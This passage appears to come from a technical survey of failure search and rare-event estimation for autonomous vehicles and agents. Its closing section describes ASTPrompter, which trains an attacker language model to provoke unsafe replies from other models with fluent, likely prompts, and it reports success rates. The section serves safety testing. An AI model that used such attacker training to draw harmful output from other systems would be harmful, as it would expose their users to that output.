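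*Scenic* is a programming language for describing scenarios. In *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, Fremont, Kim and colleagues (2020) used it to describe a pedestrian who hesitates while a car turns right at a junction. The pedestrian starts 7 to 15 seconds after the car does, walks 4 to 7 metres, stands still for 1 to 3 seconds and then goes on. The code `walkDistance (4, 7)` draws the distance uniformly from that range. A program defines a probability distribution over scenarios (*Scenic*, 2020), so the same program can also supply the disturbance model if its distributions match real traffic.

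The companion tool *VerifAI* takes the system under test, a Scenic program and a requirement, and searches for failures with the usual falsification loop, using random sampling or a guided search. *A Scenario-Based Platform for Testing Autonomous Vehicle Behavior Prediction Models in Simulation* (2021) describes a sampler for cars that must meet several requirements at once. It favours scenarios in which the car does badly on many requirements, giving more weight to the important ones.

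A search can also return a description of disturbances that cause failures, instead of a single run. Corso and Kochenderfer (2020), in *Interpretable Safety Validation for Autonomous Vehicles*, searched for short statements about the disturbances, written in signal temporal logic, and preferred statements that produce likely failures. Such a statement might be "the pedestrian speeds up during the first second". In left-turn and crosswalk scenarios, their method found more failures, and more likely ones, than an importance-sampling baseline. An engineer can read the statement and see what the failures have in common.

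### Collisions the car could not have avoided

In two of the three crosswalk scenarios, the search returned a pedestrian who walked into the car. Corso, Du and colleagues (2019), in *Adaptive Stress Testing with Reward Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicle Validation*, dealt with this by counting a collision as a failure only if the car was at fault. They judged fault using *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (RSS), a set of mathematical driving rules that would prevent all collisions if everyone on the road followed them.

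RSS sets a minimum safe distance along the road and another one sideways. For a car that travels at speed $v$ towards a pedestrian and reacts instantly, the distance along the road is $v^2/2b$, where $b$ is the braking that the rules require. At 25 miles per hour (11.2 metres per second) and the 0.7 g of braking used in the study, that is 9.1 metres. The car has to respond once both distances are too short. If the distance along the road was the last to become too short, the car must brake. If the sideways distance was the last, the car must not drift towards the pedestrian, so under RSS it is blameless when someone walks into its side as it passes.

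Corso and colleagues marked each time step as proper or improper and required a minimum share of improper steps before a collision counted as a failure. They also replaced the miss distance in the reward with that share. (As printed, the formula lowers the reward for runs with more improper steps, which would steer the search away from bad driving, so the sign is evidently an error.) They trained a network with each reward and sampled 1,000 runs from each. With the original reward, the car was not at fault in the most common type of collision. With the new one, every collision included some improper driving, and in most of them the car drove improperly more than a quarter of the time. In one example, sensor noise kept the car from stopping for a pedestrian who had walked out in front of it.

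The verdict on who is at fault depends on the numbers used in the rules. The simulated car had no reaction delay, so the researchers set the delay in the rules to zero. With a delay of half a second, the safe distance in the example grows from 9.1 to 15.6 metres, and the car would be at fault in some collisions where the pedestrian is at fault under the original setting.

Humeniuk, Hamdaqa and colleagues (2026), in *Dynasto*, applied a similar idea to a two-lane highway, but they judged the other car's driving. A network controls that car, which is hostile, and earns 30 points for a valid collision and loses points for an invalid one. A collision is invalid if the hostile car cut in or braked without leaving a safe distance, or hit the tested car from behind. The rules follow ISO 34502, an international standard for scenario-based safety evaluation that defines 24 critical highway scenarios.

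Their safe distance assumes that the tested car reacts within 0.2 seconds and can brake as hard as the other car. If both cars travel at 30 metres per second (67 miles per hour), the safe distance is only 11 metres, which they cover in less than 0.4 seconds. A human driver would find a cut-in that close alarming. Under the rule, the tested car is still at fault for a collision that follows, on the grounds that a computer has time to react.

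### The same failure again and again

Adaptive stress testing looks for the best path, so it tends to return many versions of one failure. In a scenario with two cars and two pedestrians, Corso and colleagues used tree search to find 25 failures. In all 25, the leading car stopped well before the crossing and a pedestrian then walked up to it.

Corso and colleagues added a bonus for failures that differ from those already found. To compare two paths, the program cuts each into the same number of segments, finds the centre of each segment, and averages the distances between matching centres. With this bonus and the same number of iterations, the search returned 15 failures of the old type, six in which the second car came too close to the first, and four in which the leading car braked too little for a pedestrian on the crossing. With the bonus, the search no longer ranks failures by likelihood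 alone. They tested the fault rules and the bonus separately and left combining them for future work.

Another remedy is to sort the failures afterwards. Humeniuk and colleagues described each collision as a sequence of events, such as a cut-in followed by braking, and grouped similar sequences. This reduced about 200 different failures for each of two driving controllers to about 12 patterns. Before grouping them, they had replayed the hostile car's moves from other starting positions and speeds, which gave 60–70% more valid failures than the network alone.

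These studies used simple driving software. In *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles*, Warner, Eddy and colleagues (2026) worked with engineers from Torc Robotics to test the planning software of a commercial self-driving truck, which crashed far less often. In their tests, a vehicle cuts in ahead of the truck, and the search controls only the error in the truck's estimate of where that vehicle is. When the errors were chosen at random, IDM, a simple driving model, collided in 40.1% of runs. The commercial planner had no collisions in 2,000 runs, which took 26 hours.

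| Method | Training runs | Test runs | Test runs with a collision | Average log-probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct Monte Carlo | none | 2,000 | 0% | not applicable |
| Adaptive stress testing | 1,000 | 300 | 94.6% | −2,870 |
| Diffusion-based sampling | 1,000 | 300 | 3.1% | −1,491 |

*Diffusion-based sampling* repeatedly retrains a diffusion model on the most dangerous 30% of its own samples. It found only nine collisions, but Warner and colleagues judged them more varied, and about as likely as ordinary random runs. Adaptive stress testing found collisions almost every time, but nearly all followed one pattern. Their noise was less likely by a factor of about $10^{600}$, so the method failed at its goal of finding the most likely failure.

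Part of the reason is the size of the penalty for failing to cause a collision. With a penalty of 1,000, 72% of short tuning runs ended in a collision, and the average log-probability was −2,124. With a penalty of 10,000, 96% ended in a collision, and the average log-probability was −5,360.

The truck could not have avoided four of the nine diffusion collisions, because it would have had to brake harder than 7 metres per second squared. Warner and colleagues attributed the other five to the planner.

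They also looked for structure in 300 of the collisions found by adaptive stress testing. Using principal component analysis, which finds the main directions in which data varies, they sorted the noise into three groups and calculated a typical pattern for each. Replaying these patterns caused collisions in the original scenario and in similar ones. An engineer can then study three patterns instead of 300 runs. However, the first three components explained only about 40% of the variation in errors along the road.

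The noise model came from a specification, not from measurements. In this model, the standard deviation of the error along the road grows with distance, reaching 2 metres at a distance of 50 metres. The model also treats the errors at successive steps as independent. If a real sensor's errors persist from one step to the next, as in the earlier example of low sun, some of these collisions may be much more likely than their scores suggest.

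### From the simulator to a test track

A simulated collision may depend on something that the simulator gets wrong. To find out how often this happens, Fremont and colleagues repeated simulated tests with a real car at GoMentum Station, a test site in Concord, California. They built a detailed digital copy of the site and ran the same driving software, Baidu's open-source Apollo, in both places. The car's centre had to stay more than 2.5 metres from the pedestrian's centre. The front bumper is 2.1 metres from the car's centre, so at the limit the pedestrian's centre may be only 40 centimetres from the bumper.

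VerifAI simulated 1,294 versions of the hesitating pedestrian scenario, and about 2% broke the requirement. The researchers chose seven of these runs as test cases for the track. Two had failed in simulation, three were marginal (they had passed, but with settings close to ones that failed), and two were safe, with only passing runs around them. On the track, a motor pulled a pedestrian dummy across the road.

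| Test cases | Result in simulation | Runs on the track | Runs that broke the requirement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 failing | Broke the requirement | 8 | 5, including one collision |
| 3 marginal | Met it | 10 | 1 |
| 2 safe | Met it | 5 | 0 |

On the track, the simulated failures recurred in five of eight runs (62.5%) and the simulated passes in 14 of 15 (93.3%). If the runs were independent, a difference this large in track failure rates between the two groups would arise by chance less than 1% of the time. But the eight runs of simulated failures repeat only two test cases, both from the same region of the settings. The simulator also predicted failures when the pedestrian set off late, but these were hard to stage with the track equipment.

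How close the simulated car came to failure poorly predicted how close the real car would come. In one marginal case the simulated car stayed 5.85 metres away, further than in one of the safe cases, but the real car once came within 1.94 metres. In another marginal case, the distance ranged from 3.4 to 14.4 metres over five runs of the same test.

Some of this variation came from the equipment. The dummy could not start automatically, so a person started it at the end of a countdown. To separate such errors from errors in the simulator, the researchers took measurements from four of the track runs and used them to simulate each run five more times. The paths still differed by 5 to 11 metres or seconds at their worst point. The simulated car turned more sharply, perhaps because the simulator didn't model a slight uphill slope properly. The five simulations also differed from one another, because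 Apollo doesn't always behave the same way in the same situation.

Replaying the six unsafe runs showed why the car had failed. In the run that ended in a collision, it had not detected the pedestrian for at least a second beforehand. In another, it wrongly predicted that the pedestrian would walk around it. In the other four, it kept switching between yielding and driving on. The search had thus led the researchers to faults in the real car's software. Eight people needed half a day to set up the track and another half a day for about 25 runs. Testing all 1,294 cases this way would be impractical, so researchers need a good way to choose which ones to run.

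### Standards and recalls

United Nations guidelines on automated driving combine simulation with track tests, tests on public roads, an audit of the manufacturer and monitoring of vehicles in service. Monitoring is needed because a search can only find failures that occur in its scenarios and violate its requirements.

A recall by Waymo shows how a failure can get past testing. All US states require drivers to stop for a school bus with flashing red lights and an extended stop arm. In autumn 2025, Waymo's cars in Austin and Atlanta slowed or stopped for such buses and then drove past them. CBS News' *Waymo recalls more than 3,000 vehicles over faulty software* reports that the recall covered 3,067 cars and that 20 incidents in Austin and six in Atlanta were known by 5 December. According to Waymo's filing, quoted in *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Recalled After School Bus Violations*, the software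 also had instructions not to hold up priority vehicles, including school buses. It could therefore classify a waiting car as being in the bus's way and drive on.

This failure can happen without a strange pedestrian or sensor noise. Waymo reported no collisions from it, so a search that counts only collisions as failures would have passed all of these runs. To catch it, the tester has to add a requirement that the car stay behind the bus until the lights go off. The faulty software reached public roads, so Waymo's tests either didn't include this situation, didn't count it as a failure, or gave it too little weight.

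Searches that target the most dangerous situations can also miss failures in easier ones. *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) compared eight autopilots and found that some failed in test cases that were not among the most critical. Such failures were more common in *end-to-end* systems, where one neural network turns sensor data directly into driving, than in systems made of separate modules.

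Waymo said it had fixed the software by 17 November 2025, and its safety chief told KSAT that the cars now did better than human drivers around school buses (*Waymo recalls certain models after reports of vehicles not stopping*, 2025). A year later, the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration opened an inquiry into 2,895 Waymo vehicles because most of the incidents had happened after the fix. Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March 2026, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*.

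Other recalls in 2026 involved situations that a crosswalk or highway scenario doesn't contain. In April an empty Waymo car failed to stop at a flooded section of a road with a 40 mph limit, and the company recalled 3,791 vehicles (Fox Business, *Waymo recalls massive autonomous fleet after incident flags major safety issue*). In November it issued two more recalls (The Straits Times, *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*). One concerned cars that drove into closed freeway lanes. The other followed a collision in which a car had obeyed a police officer's signals until something briefly blocked its view of the officer. A search could vary how long the view was blocked and probably find the collision quickly, but only if someone had put a police officer into the scenario.

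## Estimating how often failures happen

A list of failures doesn't show how often a system fails in real use. In their tests of a commercial truck, Warner and colleagues got collisions in 94.6% of runs with adaptive stress testing and in none of 2,000 random runs. The 94.6% reflects how hard the search pushed the sensor errors towards a collision. To estimate the failure rate in real use from such runs, testers have to know how much more likely the search made each run, and correct for this with *importance sampling*.

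### Weighting each failure

The tester draws $N$ runs from a *proposal distribution* $q$, which makes failures common, instead of from the disturbance model $p$. The estimate of the failure probability is

$$\hat P_{\text{fail}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \frac{p(x_i)}{q(x_i)}\,\mathbb{1}\{x_i \text{ fails}\}$$

The ratio $p/q$ is the *weight* of a run. If the proposal makes a run 50 times as common as in real use, a failure in that run counts as one-fiftieth of a failure. The estimate is correct on average as long as every failing run possible under $p$ is also possible under $q$.

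The error of an importance sampling estimate depends on how much the weights vary. Corso and colleagues show that the ideal proposal is the failure distribution, which gives each failing run the probability $p(x)/P_{\text{fail}}$ and every other run zero. Every run drawn from it has a weight of exactly $P_{\text{fail}}$, so a single run would give the right answer. Testers can't use it directly, because its formula contains $P_{\text{fail}}$, the number they want to find. Practical methods look for a proposal close to the failure distribution.

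### Failures above 4 and below −4

Suppose the only disturbance is one number with a standard normal distribution, and the system fails when that number exceeds 4. The true failure probability is 3.17 × 10⁻⁵, or about 1 in 32,000. With 1,000 direct samples, a tester has a 97% chance of seeing no failures and estimating zero. Otherwise, the tester almost always sees one failure and estimates 0.001, about 32 times the true value. The relative error is about 560%.

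Now the tester draws 1,000 samples from a normal distribution centred on 4. About half of them are failures. A sample at $x$ has a weight of $e^{8-4x}$, which is 0.00034 at 4 and 0.000006 at 5. The relative error falls to about 7%. Direct sampling would need about seven million samples to match that.

If the system also fails below −4, the true failure probability doubles. The proposal centred on 4 produces a value below −4 about six times in 10¹⁶ samples, so in practice the tester never sees these failures. The tester still estimates a probability of about 3.17 × 10⁻⁵, half the true rate, and still calculates an error of about 7%.

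The estimate is still correct on average, but that doesn't make it useful. A sample below −4 would have a weight of more than 26 billion, and the estimated probability would be above 26 million. The average matches the true probability only because it includes these rare, impossible estimates.

Corso and colleagues recommend watching for large weights as a sign of a poor proposal. This check fails here because the huge weights belong to samples that the tester never draws. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026), which applies importance sampling to language models, calls the problem *under-coverage*. Finding out that the second region exists is hard, but a tester who knows about both regions can easily fix the problem by drawing half the samples around 4 and half around −4, which gives a relative error of 7% for the full rate.

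### The cross-entropy method

The *cross-entropy method* learns a proposal in rounds. The tester chooses a family of distributions with adjustable parameters, such as normal distributions with a movable centre, and starts close to the disturbance model. In each round, the program draws a batch of runs, selects the most dangerous (often the top 1% to 20%), and adjusts the parameters to make similar runs more likely. It weights the selected runs so that the proposal moves towards the failure distribution. Without the weights, the proposal would drift towards ever more extreme disturbances. Once a batch contains enough failures, the program selects those instead of the top percentage.

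In the example with failures above 4, suppose the program keeps the top 10% and moves only the centre. With large batches, the top 10% of the first batch lies above 1.28 and averages about 1.75, which becomes the new centre. In the second round, the centre moves to about 3.3. In the third, about a quarter of the samples exceed 4, and the centre moves to about 4.2. The tester then draws a fresh batch from this distribution and calculates the weighted estimate.

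The result can be no better than the best distribution in the chosen family. For example, a single normal distribution of fixed width can't be centred on both 4 and −4, however many rounds the program runs. The method also needs a score, such as a miss distance, to identify the most dangerous runs when a batch contains no failures.

### Splitting

*Splitting* works without a family of distributions. It breaks a rare failure into stages that are each fairly common, and multiplies their probabilities. If $\epsilon_1, \epsilon_2, \dots$ are ever smaller miss distances, the last of which counts as a failure, then

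$$P_{\text{fail}} = P(d<\epsilon_1)\times P(d<\epsilon_2 \mid d<\epsilon_1)\times \cdots$$

The program starts with, say, 1,000 random runs and keeps the 100 that came closest to failure. It copies them until it has 1,000 again and makes small random changes to the disturbances in each copy. It accepts or rejects each change by a rule that keeps the copies distributed like real runs that come at least that close to failure. It then keeps the closest 100 of the new set and repeats the process until every run it keeps is a failure.

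Suppose a failure has a probability of 0.0001 and the program reaches it in four stages, each with a probability of 0.1. With 1,000 runs per stage, each stage has a relative error of $\sqrt{0.9/100}$, or about 9.5%. If the stages are independent, the combined error is twice that, about 19%. Direct Monte Carlo with the same 4,000 runs would have an error of about 160%, and it would need about 280,000 runs to match 19%.

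In practice, copies of the same run resemble one another, so the stages are not independent and the real error is larger. Splitting can also miss whole types of failure. If a fault makes a car accelerate suddenly on an open road, slightly different versions of that run may contain no near miss, so the program discards them at the first stage. All later copies then come from runs that were approaching some other type of failure.

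Corso and colleagues say that splitting copes better with many disturbances than the cross-entropy method. Engineers consulted for *From Research to Practice* (2026), an industry review of driving-system tests, already use a version of splitting called *subset simulation*, but they named the large number of variables in a scenario as a key limitation. *Efficient rare event estimation for multimodal and high-dimensional system reliability* (2025) combines subset simulation with importance sampling for systems that fail in several separate regions.

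### Six cars on a highway

*Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation* (O'Kelly, Sinha and colleagues, 2018) applies the cross-entropy method to a simulated two-kilometre stretch of Interstate 80 in California. The tested car shares the road with five others, which are driven by a neural network trained on recordings of traffic there. The disturbances are the starting positions, angles and speeds, and 404 of the network's weights, which determine how the five cars drive. A run counts as dangerous if the *time to collision*, the time until the tested car would hit another vehicle, falls below a small fraction of a second.

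The learned proposal boxed in the tested car and made the cars behind it 20% faster. It produced 2 to 20 times as many dangerous events as direct Monte Carlo, far less than the factor of 7,000 in the example with one number. With hundreds of disturbances, the weights become numerically unstable, so the researchers kept the proposal close to normal traffic.

Learning the proposal also takes runs. For a car that drives mainly by lidar, the researchers used 500,000 runs (100 rounds of 5,000) to learn it and another 100,000 to estimate the rate. At the strictest threshold, the estimate was 19.8 in a million, with a standard error of 8.9. Direct Monte Carlo with all 600,000 runs would have given a standard error of about 5. For a second car, which drives by camera and takes about 15 times as long to simulate, they used only 20,000 runs for learning. At the strictest threshold, 50,000 further runs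 gave a standard error of 18 in a million, compared with 46 for 50,000 direct runs, so the method was worthwhile for this car.

The weighted estimates also tended to be low. O'Kelly and colleagues compared them with direct estimates at four thresholds for each car, and the weighted estimate was lower in seven of the eight comparisons, using the lidar car's largest direct sample of 1.3 million runs. The biggest gap was for the camera car, with a weighted estimate of 190 in a million and a direct estimate of 432, a difference of about two and a half standard errors. (The caption attributes the camera car's figures to the lidar car, evidently by mistake.) Chance may explain the pattern, because the eight comparisons overlap, since a run that counts at a strict threshold also counts at a looser one. But the estimates would also be low if the proposal distribution missed some dangerous situations.

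### Learning from weaker versions

Some systems give no score to guide a search for failures. *Rigorous Agent Evaluation* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2018) tested two neural-network agents at DeepMind, one driving a simulated racing car and the other keeping a simulated humanoid upright. The only result of each run was whether the agent failed, by hitting a wall or falling over. The humanoid fell about once in 110,000 runs, so a program would have had almost no falls to learn from.

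They trained a network on failures from earlier in training, when the same agents were worse. The network predicts the chance that a run fails given its starting condition, which is the shape of the track or the humanoid's initial pose. To find a failure, the program draws many starting conditions and tries the one with the highest predicted chance of failure.

To estimate the failure rate, the program keeps each randomly drawn start with a probability equal to the square root of its predicted failure chance. It keeps about half of the starts with a predicted chance of 25% and a tenth of those with 1%. A failure counts as 2 in the first group and 10 in the second, and the program multiplies the average count by the share of starts it keeps. It uses the square root because chance events during a run also affect whether a start leads to a failure. If the start alone decided the outcome, the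 ideal proposal would again be the failure distribution.

| | Runs to find a failure: random | Guided | Runs to estimate the rate: random | Guided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Racing car | 1,000 | 5 | 11,000 | 750 |
| Humanoid | 110,000 | 33 | 510,000 | 15,000 |

Uesato and colleagues report that guidance reduced the number of trials needed to find a failure by factors of 198 and 3,100, but reduced the number needed to estimate the failure rate by factors of only 14 and 34. The figures for finding a failure are medians over five agents, and the rate estimates had to be within a factor of three of the truth 95% of the time. A search needs only one failure, so it can keep returning to the worst starting conditions, while a rate estimate has to cover every kind of starting condition from which the agent might fail.

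Estimating the humanoid's failure rate directly would take more runs than the 300,000 used to train it. This makes it hard to choose between versions of an agent. When the researchers compared 50 versions of the humanoid by random testing, 36 never fell, so the test could not rank those 36. Using the guided estimates, they selected a version more than three times as reliable as the one they would have chosen by random testing.

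All of this assumes that weaker agents fail in ways related to the final agent's failures. If late training removes the old faults and introduces a new one, the predictor may assign the new one a low probability, and the estimate will usually be too low. Predictors trained on weaker agents tend to overestimate the chance of failure, which gives some protection. Uesato and colleagues also suggest running direct Monte Carlo alongside the guided method and using its estimate if it finds at least several failures, which at worst doubles the computation.

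### Dense reinforcement learning

In *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (Feng, Sun and colleagues, *Nature*, 2023), the cars around the car being tested drive as in recorded traffic nearly all the time. A neural network decides when one of them should make a dangerous manoeuvre, which manoeuvre, and with what probability. The weight of a run is a product over its time steps, and every step of ordinary driving contributes a factor of exactly 1. This keeps the weights manageable even on a 25-kilometre drive with many cars.

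Reinforcement learning had trouble with this task because crashes are so rare that nearly all the training data is uninformative. The researchers therefore removed every moment when a crash was not possible within about a second and joined the rest together. In a comparison where the network only had to cause crashes, this removed 99.3% of the time steps. The network trained on the remaining data learned to cause crashes, while one trained on all the data learned nothing.

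For estimating rates, the reward for a crash is negative, and its size grows with the weight of the run. The network therefore does best when crashes have small weights, which also makes the variance of the estimate small.

On a two-lane highway, the car crashed in 1.58 of every ten million ordinary 400-metre tests and in about 1 of every 310 tests with the trained traffic. Feng and colleagues counted the tests needed to estimate the crash rate to within 30% with 90% confidence. Direct simulation took 190 million tests, and simulation with the trained traffic took 91,000 on average. Across seven combinations of road and distance, the trained traffic cut the number of tests by a factor of 940 to 2,300. These counts don't include training the traffic.

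They checked the weighted rates against 234 million direct tests and also compared the types and severity of crashes. The results agreed within their precision, but at that crash rate the direct tests contain only about 37 crashes. Those 37 are enough for a rough check of the overall rate, but they give little information about a type of crash that makes up a few per cent of the total.

In one variant, the network learned from tests it had chosen itself instead of tests chosen by a fixed method. The number of crashes rose steadily during training, but the weighted estimate of the crash rate came out too low. A tester who judged the proposal by its crash count would therefore have preferred the wrong version.

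They also tested a real car on two tracks in Michigan, surrounded by simulated traffic that the car's software treated as real. The estimates took 156 and 117 tests to reach a precision that, by calculation, would take 25 million and 21 million direct tests, a speed-up of about 100,000 times. The estimates can't be checked directly, because nobody can run that many track tests. With so few tests, the confidence interval also depends heavily on which crashes happened to occur. The method varied only the road layout and the movements of other vehicles, not conditions such as weather.

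### Replacing the system with a model

*Bayesian Safety Validation for Failure Probability Estimation of Black-Box Systems* describes a way to use far fewer runs. The researchers fitted a *Gaussian process*, a statistical model that predicts the chance of failure at any input and estimates how uncertain that prediction is. In each round, the program chooses three new inputs to test: one where the prediction is most uncertain, one on the predicted boundary between failing and passing, and a likely input inside the predicted failure region.

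The first of these rules is meant to prevent the method from missing failure regions. The researchers tested the method on invented problems with known failure rates, two of which have separate failure regions. They report more accurate estimates than the methods they compared it with, using orders of magnitude fewer runs. They also applied it to a neural network that finds the runway in camera images during landing, varying the angle of approach and the distance to the runway. At the time of publication, they were using the method to support FAA certification of an autonomous cargo aircraft.

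For a system that always gives the same output for the same input, the final estimate uses the model instead of the system. The program checks a grid of 500 by 500 inputs and adds up the likelihoods of those that the model predicts will fail. This takes no further runs of the system, but any mistake in the model directly affects the estimate, and no weighting corrects it. The grid also limits the number of input variables, because with six instead of two it would have about 10¹⁶ points.

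### When a search finds nothing

If each random run fails with probability $p$, the chance of seeing no failures in $N$ runs is about $e^{-Np}$. This falls to 5% when $Np$ is about 3, so $N$ runs without a failure give a 95% upper limit of about $3/N$ on the failure rate. The commercial truck had no collisions in 2,000 random runs, which puts its collision rate below 0.15% at the same confidence, under that test's model of sensor errors. Adaptive stress testing did find collisions, but they are consistent with this limit because they show that a failure is possible, not how likely it is.

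Corso and colleagues give a much looser limit, based on Hoeffding's inequality, a general bound on how far an average can stray from its true value. Showing that a failure probability is below 1 in 10,000 takes 30,000 clean runs with the $3/N$ rule and about 184 million with their formula. Their formula needs more runs because Hoeffding's inequality ignores how much less the observed failure rate varies when failures are rare.

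A directed search that finds nothing gives no such limit, because its runs don't each have probability $p$ of failing. *Co-simulation-Based Safety-Assessment of Black-Box Maritime Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026) counts a system as safe if a finite exploration finds no failure, though it accepts that falsification doesn't prove safety. This criterion can be weak because one search can miss failures that another finds, as happened with deep reinforcement learning at the pedestrian crossing and with Part-X on a gearbox requirement.

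One alternative is to measure how well the tested disturbances fill the space of possible ones, for example by the size of the largest gap between them. Corso and colleagues describe several such *coverage* measures, which don't need a disturbance model. They work for a few variables, but with 300 variables, testing every combination of just a high and a low value for each would take about 10⁹⁰ runs.

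*Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (2026) proposes an importance-sampling estimate with a guarantee that holds for a finite number of runs. In general, such a guarantee needs a limit on the weights, since otherwise a failure that the proposal almost never draws can change the answer by any amount. A simple way to limit them is to draw half of the runs from the disturbance model itself, which keeps every weight at or below 2. Then, if none of the $N$ runs fails, the failure probability is below about $6/N$.

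In the example with failures on both sides, 500 of the 1,000 samples would then be ordinary random ones. The tester would still have a 98% chance of seeing no failure below −4, and would still report about half the true rate. But the tester could put the probability of any kind of failure missing from the 500 random samples below 0.6%. This limit is valid, though about 190 times the true probability of a value below −4.

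## Searching for prompts that make language models fail

Testers of language models usually start without a disturbance model or a miss distance. Few have records of what users type, and there is no natural unit for measuring how far a harmless reply is from a harmful one. Researchers who apply these searches to language models have to choose substitutes, and those choices largely determine which failures they find.

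### Perplexity in place of likelihood

*ASTPrompter* (Hardy, Liu and colleagues, 2024) applies adaptive stress testing to text. The system under test is a language model with fixed weights, the *defender*, and a second model, the *attacker*, writes the disturbances. Each run starts from a harmless Reddit comment. The attacker and defender take turns continuing the text, attacker first, until each has written three passages. The run counts as a failure if a judge rates the defender's text as unsafe. In the later version of the work, the judge is Llama Guard 3, a safety classifier that returns the probability that a text is unsafe.

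The defenders are *base models*, which have learned to continue text but haven't been trained as assistants. The results therefore don't show how a finished chatbot would respond to the same text.

To measure likelihood, Hardy and colleagues use *perplexity*. A language model writes in *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words, and it gives every possible next token a probability. For a text of $n$ tokens, where $p_i$ is the probability of token $i$ given everything before it,

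$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log p_i\right)$$

If every token has a probability of 1 in 10, the perplexity is 10. Ordinary prose has a much lower perplexity than gibberish. Hardy and colleagues take the probabilities from the defender, so a prompt with low perplexity is one that the defender could plausibly have generated.

Many search methods reward a prompt only for making the model fail, and they often produce strings of words that nobody would type. Hardy and colleagues give several reasons to prefer likely prompts. A likely prompt can come up in ordinary use, so it can cause a failure for someone who wasn't looking for one. Developers can block gibberish by rejecting text with high perplexity, but this filter lets fluent text through. The researchers also want to use the failing texts as negative examples when a model is first trained, and they cite evidence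 that models learn better from text with low perplexity.

Their reward for one turn is

$$R = \alpha\,u(\text{reply}) + \zeta\,u(\text{prompt and reply}) - \gamma \log(\text{perplexity of the prompt})$$

where $u$ is the judge's score, between 0 and 1, and $\alpha$, $\zeta$ and $\gamma$ are weights. The second term is there for passages that are harmless separately and harmful together.

Unlike the original reward, this one has no bonus for failures, so a fluent, harmless exchange can score higher than a harmful one. Suppose prompt A has a perplexity of 50 and leads to a reply with a harm score of 0.9, while prompt B has a perplexity of 15 and leads to a reply with a harm score of 0.1. With $\alpha = 1$ and the second term left out, A's reward is 0.51 and B's is −0.17 when $\gamma = 0.1$. When $\gamma = 1$, A's reward is −3.0 and B's is −2.6, so B ranks higher even though its reply is almost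 harmless. The method therefore searches for a compromise between harm and likelihood, which the tester sets through $\gamma$, rather than for the most likely failure.

Unlike probability, perplexity also averages over the length of the text. Five tokens with a probability of 0.1 each have a perplexity of 10, and twenty tokens with a probability of 0.2 each have a perplexity of 5. The reward is higher for the second text, although as a whole it is about a billion times less likely. Without the averaging, the search would tend towards very short prompts.

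A larger difference is that the disturbance model for aircraft described how pilots behave, whereas this one describes the text the defender itself would write. A model trained on internet text imitates the people who write there, so its text probably overlaps with real Reddit comments. It may be very different from the questions users send to a chatbot about medicines. A prompt with low perplexity is therefore plausible text, but perplexity doesn't measure how often users will send it.

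### Success rate against likelihood

Hardy, Liu and colleagues (2025) published the final version of *ASTPrompter* at EMNLP, a conference on language technology. In the abstract, they claim a success rate 5.1 times higher on the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1, using inputs 2.1 times as likely, but they don't name the method they compare it with. In the detailed results, they got unsafe text in 39.0% of cases, against 7.4% for a copy of Llama they had trained on a public collection of text known to provoke toxic continuations. The ratio is 5.3, so this is probably the comparison behind the claim. Across Llama, Mistral, Qwen and TinyLlama, the success rate ranged from 22% to 75.8%.

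An earlier version gave a very different picture of the same Llama model. It used another judge, a toxicity classifier called Detoxify, and a somewhat different training procedure. The table shows the results with Llama as the defender. (Hardy and colleagues report average logarithms, converted here to perplexities.)

| Source of the attacking text | Replies judged toxic | Perplexity of the attacking text |
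|---|---|---|
| Llama without extra training | 2.2% | 24 |
| Prompts that people wrote to provoke chatbots | 9.0% | 135 |
| Llama trained on the toxic-text collection | 14.0% | 41 |
| ASTPrompter, attacker trained against Llama | 8.0% | 16 |
| ASTPrompter, attacker trained against GPT-2 | 45.4% | 139 |

The attacker trained against Llama wrote the most natural text in the table but caused fewer toxic replies than the simpler method in the third row. The attacker trained against GPT-2, a much smaller and older model, had by far the highest success rate, and its text was about as unlikely under Llama as the human provocations. Each result comes from a single training run, so some differences may be due to chance.

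Hardy and colleagues measured the trade-off more directly by having GPT-2 attack a copy of itself. With the full reward, 33% of replies were toxic and the attacker's text had a perplexity of about 22. Removing the perplexity term from the reward raised the share of toxic replies to 75% and the perplexity to about 53.

Removing the reward term for prompt and reply together had the opposite effect. The share of toxic replies fell to 4.5%, close to the 2.7% for an untrained attacker. Hardy and colleagues think toxic replies were too rare for the attacker to learn from unless it also earned reward for its own toxic text. The toxic text therefore often came from the attacker. The judge rated prompt and reply together as toxic in 86% of cases, so in more than half of all cases the pair was toxic although the reply alone was not. These cases resemble the collisions in which the search steered a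 pedestrian into the car.

The trained attackers tended to steer the conversation towards politics, sex or profanity. Llama's own harmful text usually contained stereotypes and no slurs, so a banned-word filter would miss it. The researchers also trained a defender on the failures, and its replies then scored 45% lower for toxicity on average. A new attacker trained against the improved defender might still find other prompts that make it fail.

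### What remains of the sequential search

Both versions train the attacker with *identity preference optimisation*, which learns from ranked pairs, although the early version presents the task as reinforcement learning and the final one describes it as single-step optimisation. The attacker writes two continuations of the same conversation, the defender replies to each, and the program ranks the two continuations by reward. It then adjusts the attacker to make the better continuation more likely relative to the worse one, up to a set margin. The margin keeps the attacker close to the model it started from, so that it still writes fluently.

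"Single-step" means one round of training accounts for both harm and likelihood. Hardy and colleagues contrast this with a method that generates prompts and then filters out the unlikely ones.

The conversations still have three turns during training. The program builds a tree by generating two exchanges from each starting comment and two more from each exchange, which gives one pair in the first turn, two in the second and four in the third. But it ranks the exchanges in each pair by their reward for that turn alone. If a harmless remark in the first turn makes an unsafe reply likely in the third, the remark's ranking doesn't reflect that.

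The aircraft search adds up the reward over a whole encounter, while ASTPrompter looks only one exchange ahead. Its tree gives the attacker practice in many situations but doesn't help it plan. Unlike Monte Carlo tree search, ASTPrompter doesn't spend more effort on promising branches.

### Dividing effort between new topics and known weaknesses

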